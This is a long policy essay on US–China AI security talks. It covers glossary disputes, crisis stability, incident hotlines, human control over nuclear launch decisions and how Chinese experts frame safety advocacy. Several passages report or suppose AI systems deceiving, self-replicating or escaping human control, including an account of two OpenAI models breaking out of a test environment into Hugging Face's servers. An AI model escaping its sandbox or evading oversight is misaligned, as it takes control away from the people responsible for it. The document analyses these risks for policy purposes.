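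The experts agreed on which 25 terms matter and explained to each other how they use them, but each team wrote its own definitions, drawn largely from its own country's documents. The teams published them in separate glossaries in August 2024, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American team warns that its definitions are not official.

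The two sides could not agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. In ordinary use, an autonomous system acts without a person's help, and an intelligent one does things that would take a person some thought. An older naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is autonomous but not very intelligent, and a chatbot that drafts a report when an analyst asks for one is the reverse. But the American glossary defines intelligence in unmanned systems as a kind of autonomous capability, and the Chinese one describes intelligent weapons as those that can make some decisions autonomously because of AI and other technologies. If each term is part of the other's definition, two governments could agree to limit autonomous weapons and then disagree about whether they had limited every weapon that uses AI.

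The definitions of autonomous weapons differ in substance too. The American team calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese team follows a 2022 government paper that would prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop them after activation and that they learn in ways people cannot predict. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys an order to return is autonomous under the American definition but falls outside the Chinese prohibition.

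In a crisis, officials would have no time to ask what the other side meant by a word. Suppose a Chinese officer reports a "loss of control" over a drone. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) defines this as an AI system failing to operate in line with the objectives people intended, so the officer may mean only that the drone has strayed off course. The American glossary applies the term only when people cannot direct or oversee a system, and mentions deception and self-replication as possible causes. An American using that definition could fear something much worse than a navigation fault.

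Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, thinks finding out why the definitions differ is as valuable as agreeing on them. That is true for scholars, but officers on duty would need one agreed meaning. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, another participant, called in September 2026 for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The existing glossaries illustrate his concern. The Chinese one requires a person to confirm critical steps such as the target and the strike, while the American one also requires that person to have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. An operator who approves a target every few seconds could meet the Chinese definition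 but not the American one.

### From malfunction to retaliation

The dialogue's case for official talks rests on crisis stability, which means that fear, haste or error does not push either side to strike first in a crisis. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao gives the example of a malfunctioning AI system that the other side interprets as "a coordinated attack". The argument is that outsiders often cannot tell an AI failure from a deliberate act, governments that distrust each other assume the worst when the evidence is unclear, and AI systems act so fast that officials have little time to check. A government may then mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. On this view, the two countries should agree beforehand on how to recognise and report such failures.

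Radars and satellites gave false alarms long before AI, so anyone making this argument has to explain why AI would make the problem worse. One reason is its speed. Another is that a failing AI system can do something that looks purposeful, such as choosing a target or writing a persuasive report, whereas a broken sensor more often produces obvious nonsense.

Distrust can make a captain much more likely to believe an alarm. Suppose a ship's warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless encounters. If the captain believes that one encounter in 1,000 is an attack, he should put the chance that an alarm is real at about 9 per cent. In a tense week he may believe that one in ten is an attack, and the chance rises to 92 per cent even though the system is no more accurate. Talks could help by giving the captain good reason to expect fewer attacks,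 but he would then be slower to believe an alarm about a real one.

In September 2026, CNN reported that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and that the chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the mistake. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war". Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that cooperation on AI safety was therefore a practical requirement of crisis management.

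The case is strong evidence that an AI error can set armed forces in motion. It is weaker evidence that talks are needed, because the Americans caught the error by checking their own intelligence, which they could have done earlier without consulting Beijing. Talks would have mattered more if the boarding had gone ahead and China had needed to decide whether the Americans had made a mistake or invented a pretext.

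### What to prevent first

In November 2025, four members of the dialogue published an exchange about which possible AI failures the two countries should try to control first. Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divided a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the harmed country responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can fail too and start another round.

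Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, then compared three ways of ranking military uses of AI by how urgently they need control:

- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by how serious it would be;
- by the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a given kind of system could cause a crisis;
- by how soon the technology will be ready for military use.

Each method has a weakness. There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, some scenarios are unforeseeable, and forecasts of technical progress go out of date. Sisson saw no reason to trust one method more than the others, but thought the two governments should choose one together. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred to start with systems close to deployment while watching for immature ones that might suddenly advance. His suggestion is probably the most workable, because officials can at least find out what their own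 forces are about to deploy.

Xiao praised the framework but moved the discussion from technology to politics. Xiao described the competition as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". To show that Sisson had touched on the same problem, Xiao quoted the remark that no accepted method exists for estimating probabilities. That reading is a stretch, because Sisson was describing a lack of data, which two close allies would also face.

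It is also unclear why trust has to come first. Countries set up ways to report accidents because they do not trust each other enough to assume an accident is innocent. Xiao has since put more weight on this point in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which argues for practical cooperation alongside competition and calls it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks on AI.

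Kahl pointed out that an agreement would be hard to verify even if the two countries trusted each other. Much AI software has both civilian and military uses, and an observer cannot easily tell which drones or satellites run on AI. A country would have to reveal a great deal to prove that it was keeping an agreement, and this might expose its weaknesses. He therefore suggested measures that would do a country little harm even if the other side cheated, and several of them would apply to the kind of incident Xiao has in mind.

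### An incident at sea

Schneider made sure players could not tell which country a scenario described, and this scenario does not identify its countries either. Countries A and B each have a warship in disputed waters. A's ship has launched six drones steered by an AI system.

1. Interference distorts the drones' satellite navigation, and they turn towards B's ship, 30 kilometres away. The AI system on B's ship classifies them as an attack. Kahl proposes that the two countries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and compare how they test military AI. With that kind of notice, B's crew would at least have expected drones in the area. But talks would not have repaired the navigation system or the classifier.
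2. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drones will arrive in ten minutes. B's captain may have set the ship's guns to fire automatically in case that is too short. Talks cannot slow the drones down, but the two governments could have promised, as Kahl also suggests, that a person must approve any use of weapons in a routine encounter.
3. The captain cannot tell error from intent, because lost drones and attacking drones look the same on radar. With a working channel and agreed terms, A could say within a minute or two that its drones are not responding. An attacker might say the same to gain time, so B would want something it can see for itself. The two navies could have agreed in advance, for example, that a ship with stray drones turns away and switches off the radar that aims its weapons.
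4. B shoots the drones down, expects a second wave and fires a missile at the ship that launched them. A's government knows that it ordered no attack, so it sees an unprovoked strike on its sailors, and it retaliates. If both governments had accepted beforehand that a ship may shoot down a stray drone without this counting as an act of war, B could have stopped after the drones and A could have accepted the loss.

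In this example, rules the navies agreed on months earlier help more than a call during the ten minutes. Talks also help a lot if B holds back the missile, because nobody has died yet and the governments have hours to find out what happened.

A cyber incident could leave even less time. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country treats the response as an attack. Several exchanges could follow before anyone picked up a telephone. He wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so one government can tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the same month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

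### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Some strategists would object that uncertainty keeps rivals cautious. If B does not know how A's systems will react when its ships come close, B may keep its distance. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy, called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Once A has explained which incidents it would treat as accidents, B knows which provocations it could pass off as accidents. B could even send drones towards A's ships to see how A reacts, and then report a malfunction.

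In the June 2026 CISS report, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel that reveals less. The two sides would use it only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, spreading or caused by someone feeding a system false signals. They would exchange a short list of facts, such as when the anomaly occurred, which sector it affected, how confident they are about who was responsible and what they have done to contain it. They would not decide who was to blame or reveal what they would do next. Shen likewise says that cooperation need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

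This answers the worry about secrets fairly well, because a government can hide its intentions while still helping its rival recognise accidents. It is less convincing against Schelling, who saw the risk of events slipping out of control as part of the threat. A government that relies on that risk loses some leverage when it makes accidents safer. This may still be worthwhile, since AI failures can also happen when the government has no wish to threaten anyone. A country could still falsely report malfunctions, but if it did so repeatedly, others would soon stop believing its true reports.

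### Calls that nobody answers

The past use of US–China military communication lines is a more serious problem for the argument. In February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had shot the balloon down. Beijing evidently treated the call as a favour it could withhold.

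Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to the structure of the Chinese system. Junior officers have little freedom to act, and she argues, as AsiaOne reports, that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response. That "may take days if not longer", far more than the ten minutes B's captain has.

In the November exchange, Xiao answered that both sides must keep official channels open even in a crisis, but didn't explain why Beijing would behave differently next time. Dong Ting makes a better case from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages to President Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. They first used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East and again in 1971 and 1973. The line settled no major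 dispute, but Dong credits it with giving leaders a few hours before they made irreversible decisions. A few hours would help after B has shot down the drones, but not while they are approaching.

Leaders could avoid the delay by approving a form for Qi's short list of facts in advance and letting duty officers send it without asking permission each time, although Qi does not go this far. Filling in the time and place of a malfunction commits a government to much less than a conversation between defence ministers does. Xiao has also proposed joint or parallel exercises on system failures and misinterpretation, which could show whether anyone replies. Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour to make sure it worked. Chinese officers could take part in similar tests only if their leaders let them answer on their own authority. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals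 that came out of the dialogue in September 2026.

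## Human control over nuclear weapons

China and the United States have publicly agreed on one of the principles that the CISS and Brookings teams discussed. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese proponents of talks cite this agreement as evidence that negotiating with Washington can work, and several want to build more detailed rules on it.

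### One sentence from Lima

According to the White House readout, both leaders accepted that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so AI could still watch for incoming missiles, estimate an enemy's plans, recommend a target or steer a warhead after launch. The readout does not define "human control" or provide any way to verify it, and it creates no legal obligation. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but this does not rule out anything specific.

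The main Chinese account, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson released a few hours later, includes both.

Discussing the agreement with reporters, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said that "you need to start somewhere".

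Even this first agreement was difficult to reach. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reports that by May 2024 the United States, Britain and France had each declared that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons, and an American official was urging China and Russia to do the same. In Lima, a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a similar text in Seoul and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the Americans had not had this agreement at the San Francisco summit a year earlier.

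After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took over a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would visibly put China at odds with Russia. He concludes that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy to reach.

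### Why proponents cite it

Sun Chenghao of CISS calls the Lima agreement a "solid foundation" for further cooperation. The two governments reached it as their competition over technology intensified, so rivalry evidently does not rule out agreement even on nuclear weapons. The state broadcaster China Central Television took a similar view in October 2026, presenting the Lima agreement as one of the steps that led to that September's agreement on a channel for AI incidents.

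The Lima sentence is less clearly a success for formal talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva round of May 2024 with producing the sentence. But Sullivan says that round had no significant results, and the negotiations took more than a year, so they must have started before it. Private contacts between senior officials probably contributed at least as much.

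Agreeing was also easier for China because the Lima sentence fit its existing position. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, notes that China had called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021. A Chinese scholar can therefore defend the sentence as China's own policy rather than a concession to the Americans.

### Sun Chenghao's plan to widen and deepen it

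Sun (2026) published his proposals in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He thought Trump's wish to be known as a peace president created an opening. Sun argues that the two countries should first widen the agreement by encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and by jointly promoting statements at the UN. He suggests they could also extend it to other weapons that serve as strong deterrents, and that Track II meetings could start working out which ones.

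Britain and France had already made the pledge, so extending it to the countries Sun names mostly means persuading Russia. China is better placed than the United States to do that, and an American official could therefore reasonably ask Beijing to try first. Sun does not discuss Russia's objections.

Sun's second proposal is to deepen the agreement. Experts from both countries would break down nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps, from deployment to the decision to fire, and look for ways AI could go wrong at each step. The governments would then agree on red lines. This work would cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to launch or hold back. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and wants both countries to weigh AI's benefits as well as its risks.

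Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, takes a stricter position than Sun. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Geiss said in a lecture at Tsinghua that countries broadly agreed nuclear command and control should be kept entirely free of AI. Sun's position is closer to what armed forces are doing. The Singapore research school RSIS reports in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that China and the United States have both been exploring AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), parts of which armed forces have long tried to automate. A total ban would be easier to state, but the two sides would first have to agree on which of their existing software counts as AI.

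### Where the red lines could fall

Sun does not say where he would draw the lines. They are hardest to draw when AI advises a leader.

An AI system that sorts sensor data might compare satellite images with radar tracks and flag possible missiles. A red line would probably allow this use because it could make warnings faster and more accurate. But RSIS points out that such a system could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack, and that secrecy limits the data available to train it.

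Yuan (2026) adds the danger that AI becomes a single point of failure in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a review of Chinese writing on the subject. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If a second system is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If the same AI model processes the data for both, they could fail together once in 1,000 days, or about every 2.7 years. The two governments could therefore allow AI to sort sensor data on condition that a separate system running different software confirms any warning.

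**Advising a leader.** Suppose the system estimates a 90 per cent chance of an attack and recommends that the president launch within eight minutes. The president still decides, so this use complies with the Lima agreement. But with eight minutes and no other source of information, the president may do little more than approve the recommendation. RSIS warns that people under pressure tend to defer to a machine that seems precise and neutral. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the Lima agreement has drawn attention away from this problem of false confidence in what leaders are told.

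Some evidence suggests that a language model's advice on launching nuclear weapons could be bad. In a King's College London study of simulated crises, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A simulation has no real consequences, so the figure does not predict what a military system would recommend, but it is still a good reason not to ask a language model whether to launch.

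A Soviet false alarm suggests a workable limit on AI's role in nuclear decisions. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI summary containing only "attack under way, high confidence" would have left out the number of missiles that made him doubt the report. The two governments could let AI present evidence and state how uncertain it is, but require that officers see the underlying data and bar AI systems from recommending a launch.

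Any limit on AI in nuclear weapons, including the Lima sentence, would forbid a system that can launch one without a human order. The case is less clear for a system that leaders switch on in a crisis so that it will retaliate if they are killed. A government could claim that a person made the decision in advance. Negotiators would have to settle whether such an order counts as human control, which the Lima sentence leaves open.

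In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University also recommends that China and the United States explore a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles and a promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The promise would address the danger that a hacked warning system could deceive an officer with full authority, which human control does not prevent.

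### Xiao Junyong's case for acting quickly

Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thinks there is little time left for a ban like the one Jiang wants to explore. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Xiao (2026) says some Americans want to develop nuclear-capable autonomous systems and deploy them in the Asia-Pacific. A malfunction, miscalculation or cyberattack could make such a system escalate a conflict, and people might have too little time to step in. Xiao calls for the two countries to work urgently towards a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, and to set up channels for managing incidents with unmanned vehicles.

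There is historical support for the urgency, since countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 and off the seabed in 1971, before anyone had put them there. It is usually easier to give up a weapon before military plans depend on it. But Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, for years. Xiao Junyong mentions only American proposals, and the United States would be reluctant to accept a ban that did not bind Russia.

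Sun is more cautious about military matters. He would rather deepen the principles the two sides already share than rush into "substantive military dialogues", and he would save more ambitious cooperation for less sensitive subjects. Xiao Junyong's ban has one practical advantage over Sun's detailed red lines. It prohibits a type of weapon rather than a way of using software, so an inspector can look inside a drone for a warhead if its owner permits it.

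### What Trump and Xi may have agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may now have reached a broader understanding. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

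These versions differ a great deal. A rule that people must take part in "any" military decision would prevent a ship from letting its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, while a rule covering only "major" actions would allow it. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since an officer who only receives a notification is arguably involved.

The Chinese record does not confirm any of the three. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's remark, not as an agreement, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. In the fuller Chinese text, Trump names "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, as an area for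 cooperation. That text records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

Xi's wording was not new either. He had used the same phrase about AI in general in his Shanghai speech in July, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported a similar appeal at the White House in September. A Chinese official would therefore have no reason to read the phrase as a new military pledge.

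Bessent may still be right, because official summaries leave things out. The main Chinese readout from Lima, for example, omitted the sentence on military AI. A promise about major military actions would presumably cover a nuclear launch, and if so, Trump has accepted the substance of what Biden agreed to. But both governments published the same sentence in 2024, whereas the evidence for the newer understanding is a television interview with a finance minister. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put it in writing there.

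### A promise that nobody can check

Neither country can inspect the software in the other's nuclear forces. Sullivan shares Kissinger's worry that software is harder to check than weapons, and adds that it is difficult to discover everything an algorithm can do. Sun also concedes that verification is a problem and that the two sides are unlikely to be open about their nuclear forces soon. Even if China let American inspectors watch an officer approve a simulated launch, its forces could change the settings the next day.

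The best reply is that the Lima promise is largely self-enforcing. Neither Xi nor an American president has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, because doing so would give up the most important decision a leader has. Breaking the promise would not bring the advantage that exceeding a limit on missile numbers would.

That reply is weaker for a government that expects to lose its weapons, or its leaders, in a first strike. RSIS puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads and America's at about 3,700. Yuan reports Chinese concern that American surveillance, improved by AI, could find China's launchers on land and at sea. Automatic retaliation becomes more attractive as this fear grows, so a promise of human control is least reliable in the crises where it matters most. Human control over the launch decision does not reduce the fear. Sun's risk assessments might reduce it if they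 also covered AI used to find the other side's weapons.

Governments can also disclose procedures without revealing software. For example, they could publish which officers must approve a launch or explain what happens if a warning system fails. The other side could not confirm all of this, but it could compare these disclosures with what it learns from exercises and spies.

### Whether the promise cost anything

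Each government may have promised only what it already intended to do. As far as outsiders can tell, neither had to cancel a weapon or change a plan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had issued its own prohibition in a national security memo a month before Lima. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) welcomed the agreement but warned that it was not binding and might never lead to a formal one.

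A proponent can answer with Sullivan's account, in which China made a diplomatic sacrifice by accepting language that Russia had opposed and that Chinese officials had resisted for months. That is evidence that Beijing will accept political losses for an agreement with Washington. It is also discouraging, because agreeing on one sentence that required no one to give up weapons took more than a year, so a rule on what information AI may give a president could take much longer.

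Rules on wider military use would require sacrifices from both militaries. China Central Television reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a strategy in early 2026 to make the American armed forces "AI-first". According to Yuan, China's forces have a goal for 2027 that includes adopting AI faster. If both governments published the strictest version of what Bessent described, their commanders would have to give up systems they want, which would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the sentence from Lima.

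## Safety advocacy under the formula of development and security

Chinese experts can hardly ask in public for a limit that would deny China a capability it wants. The official formula "development and security" calls for pursuing both at once, so experts who follow it can describe a catastrophe in strong terms as long as their remedy leaves the AI industry free to grow.

Party writers also argue that safety helps growth. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a vast distance in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a Qiushi Online commentator (2026) expanded on the comparison in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the AI horse run both fast and steadily"), describing stability without speed as stagnation and speed without stability as recklessness. The commentator argued that clear rules make innovation less uncertain by telling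 companies what they may do, so that companies invest more and the public is readier to use their products.

This is true of many ordinary risks. A hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic model if it knows who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. But the argument fails when a model's abilities are the danger, because the only safe course may be not to build it. The commentator's examples were biased algorithms, misused data and people who see only one side of an issue, none of which is a danger of that kind.

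### Checking the brakes

Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, gave an interview shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he wanted the two countries to engage in a "race to the top" on safety and to "check brakes before setting off". Xie speaks for the government rather than as an independent expert, so scholars take little risk by repeating what he says.

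The comparison suits a country that wants a bigger AI industry, since people check their brakes because they intend to drive. It also implies, though Xie did not say so, that a car should not be driven if its brakes fail the check. A proponent could use this to argue that a company must not release a model that fails its safety tests. The comparison is less apt in one respect, because it describes a check made before setting off, and AI companies have already been developing models for years.

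Xie repeatedly combined caution with requests for openness. On 17 June he told American business leaders that AI must not "grow wild", according to TMTPost's report of his speech (2026). In the same passage he warned against a new "iron curtain" and asked them to break down barriers in technology and markets. In a Newsweek interview on 30 September, he said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He did not suggest in any of these remarks when the brakes should be applied.

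### Qiushi on an intelligence explosion

The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further than Xie in describing the danger. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The journal gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name. Sinocism says that "Wen Ping", the name signed to a Qiushi commentary on AI that July, is a pen name.

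Qing Yuan's article begins with harms that have already happened, such as faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and then discusses military algorithms that misjudge a situation. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

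Qing Yuan complains that AI improves faster than governments can agree on rules, but proposes only mild remedies. Qing Yuan considers how governments could work faster, but not whether they should slow AI down. Qing Yuan's article recommends better tools for spotting risks and tracing software flaws, so that innovation and risk control advance together. It also calls for safety red lines, without naming any, and for "reasonable" room for industry to experiment.

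Qing Yuan's main sentence on safety measures comes almost word for word from Xi's speech in Shanghai in July. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the passage in English, including its list of "technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Qing Yuan therefore paired an unusually stark warning with remedies that no official could object to.

Qing Yuan wants international cooperation to start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals. But it leaves the threat to human survival until late in the process, and the article does not explain why there would be enough time.

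Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also collected Chinese reactions. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst" rather than an "intelligence explosion". "Intelligence explosion" usually means a process in which AI designs better AI and each improvement speeds up the next, whereas a "burst" could simply mean the present boom. The article describes a threat to survival on either reading, but only the first would mean that a Party journal had adopted AI researchers' account of how that threat might arise. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

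Other official and Party publications had been more dismissive that year. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026), in the Party magazine Red Flag Manuscript, called AI a production tool with no consciousness and said panic about machines replacing people could lead to "strategic misjudgment". In September, after a former Anthropic researcher claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a Foreign Ministry spokesman described the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). A week later, Yu Yongjie (2026), in Beijing Youth Daily, argued that people, not technology, have always caused humanity's disasters, and that a strong state acting for the people would keep AI beneficial.

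Two months after the spokesman's remark, Qing Yuan wrote about an equally grave danger. The spokesman was responding to a debate in which American executives wanted to slow AI down, a demand many in China distrust. Qing Yuan did not call for a slowdown. Whether a Party journal can print a prediction like this probably depends more on whether it comes with such a demand than on how frightening it is.

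### Where a warning would break the formula

Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026) is a clear example of this formula. The article appeared on Qiushi's website in July, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan accepts that loss of control is a real risk, but says that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop and use AI, and that people should instead govern it faster while they develop it.

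Academic writing can follow the same pattern. *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, 2024) discusses the possibility that AI leads to human extinction. The first recommendation in its abstract is that China should coordinate AI's development and security.

Qiushi has already published the claim that AI could threaten human survival. But a scholar would break the formula by arguing that Chinese companies should therefore stop training more powerful models until they can prove that they can control them. Such a pause would give up development for the sake of security, and Xi has called development the foundation of security.

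Zeng Yi has come closest in the Party press to putting safety ahead of development. In his People's Daily interview of January 2026, he said he preferred to slow down a little, just after praising China for coordinating development and security. Another sentence is harder to reconcile with that formula, because it accepts that safety may reduce capabilities and still puts safety first. In China Daily's translation, Zeng says that developers should not lower safety guardrails out of worry about the effect on "the model's capabilities".

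Zeng's argument is easier to publish because he separates artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, which he describes as something like a living being. If the economic benefits come from the first and the extreme danger from the second, a country could hold back superintelligence without giving up growth. The weakness of this argument is that companies may reach both by the same route. A developer that trains ever more capable general tools may not know in advance which one will become superintelligent.

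The criticism in the Chinese text also falls mostly on other countries. In Peng and Zeng (2026), the interviewer says that some developed countries have pressed the accelerator to the floor, and Zeng answers that developed countries with advanced technology have a special duty to prevent the blind pursuit of superintelligence. China officially counts itself as a developing country, so a Chinese reader could take the advice to slow down as meant mainly for Americans. The English version instead refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which includes China.

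Xue Lan, who in July sidestepped the question of a pause, has said that a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers "must be avoided", according to Pekingnology. That would limit how companies may develop AI, and it could hold back Chinese ones. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". If Xue means this, he should object to Zhipu's plan unless its engineers stay in charge.

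Zeng takes his strongest position outside the Party press, by supporting the open letter on banning superintelligence. China Daily's introduction to the interview mentions the letter's call for a temporary "prohibition", so a state newspaper can evidently report that scientists want a ban. It would be a much bigger step for a Chinese scholar to demand in the same newspaper that Chinese companies stop pursuing superintelligence.

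### Political control under the same name

Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a scholar who asks for stricter AI safety rules may also strengthen political censorship. Alex Colville objects that China's AI safety standards put the Party's political security first. Companies must satisfy these standards to launch a model in China, and Colville looked at how they might affect the answers people get.

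Some of the standards' sample test questions check whether a model recognises that calls for human rights can threaten state power. In an article for the China Media Project, Colville describes asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and instead praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some but added government-sponsored ones. Three chatbots are a small sample, but their answers are consistent with the test questions.

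The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke suggests that Beijing's fear that people will use AI to tear society apart is more immediate than its fear of rogue AI.

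China can censor a chatbot's answers about Taiwan and also regulate catastrophic risks, such as a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan argues that the official meaning of AI safety has begun to include existential risk, though Colville disputes this. The regulator can already keep a model off the market, and it could use the same power against a model that copies itself.

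It would need different tests, though, because the standards rely on test questions, which show only what a model will say. Zhong Yan points out that an AI system may act unsafely even if everything it says is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small actions into a route its designers never imagined. A model could give approved answers to every question and still break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did. So the two kinds of rules can coexist, but enforcing the political ones gives China little protection against loss of control.

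### Cover, conviction or cheap caution

Proponents may use the formula as cover for a concern they hold independently. If so, we would expect them to say more when they don't need the formula, and to have worried before officials did. Zeng meets both expectations, since he supports the letter on a ban and warned of extinction at the United Nations in 2023. But strong words also please some foreign audiences, so his more alarming statements may not be his most sincere. Better evidence would be a scholar who kept issuing the warning inside China while officials were dismissing it, for example in the week after the spokesman complained of fear-mongering.

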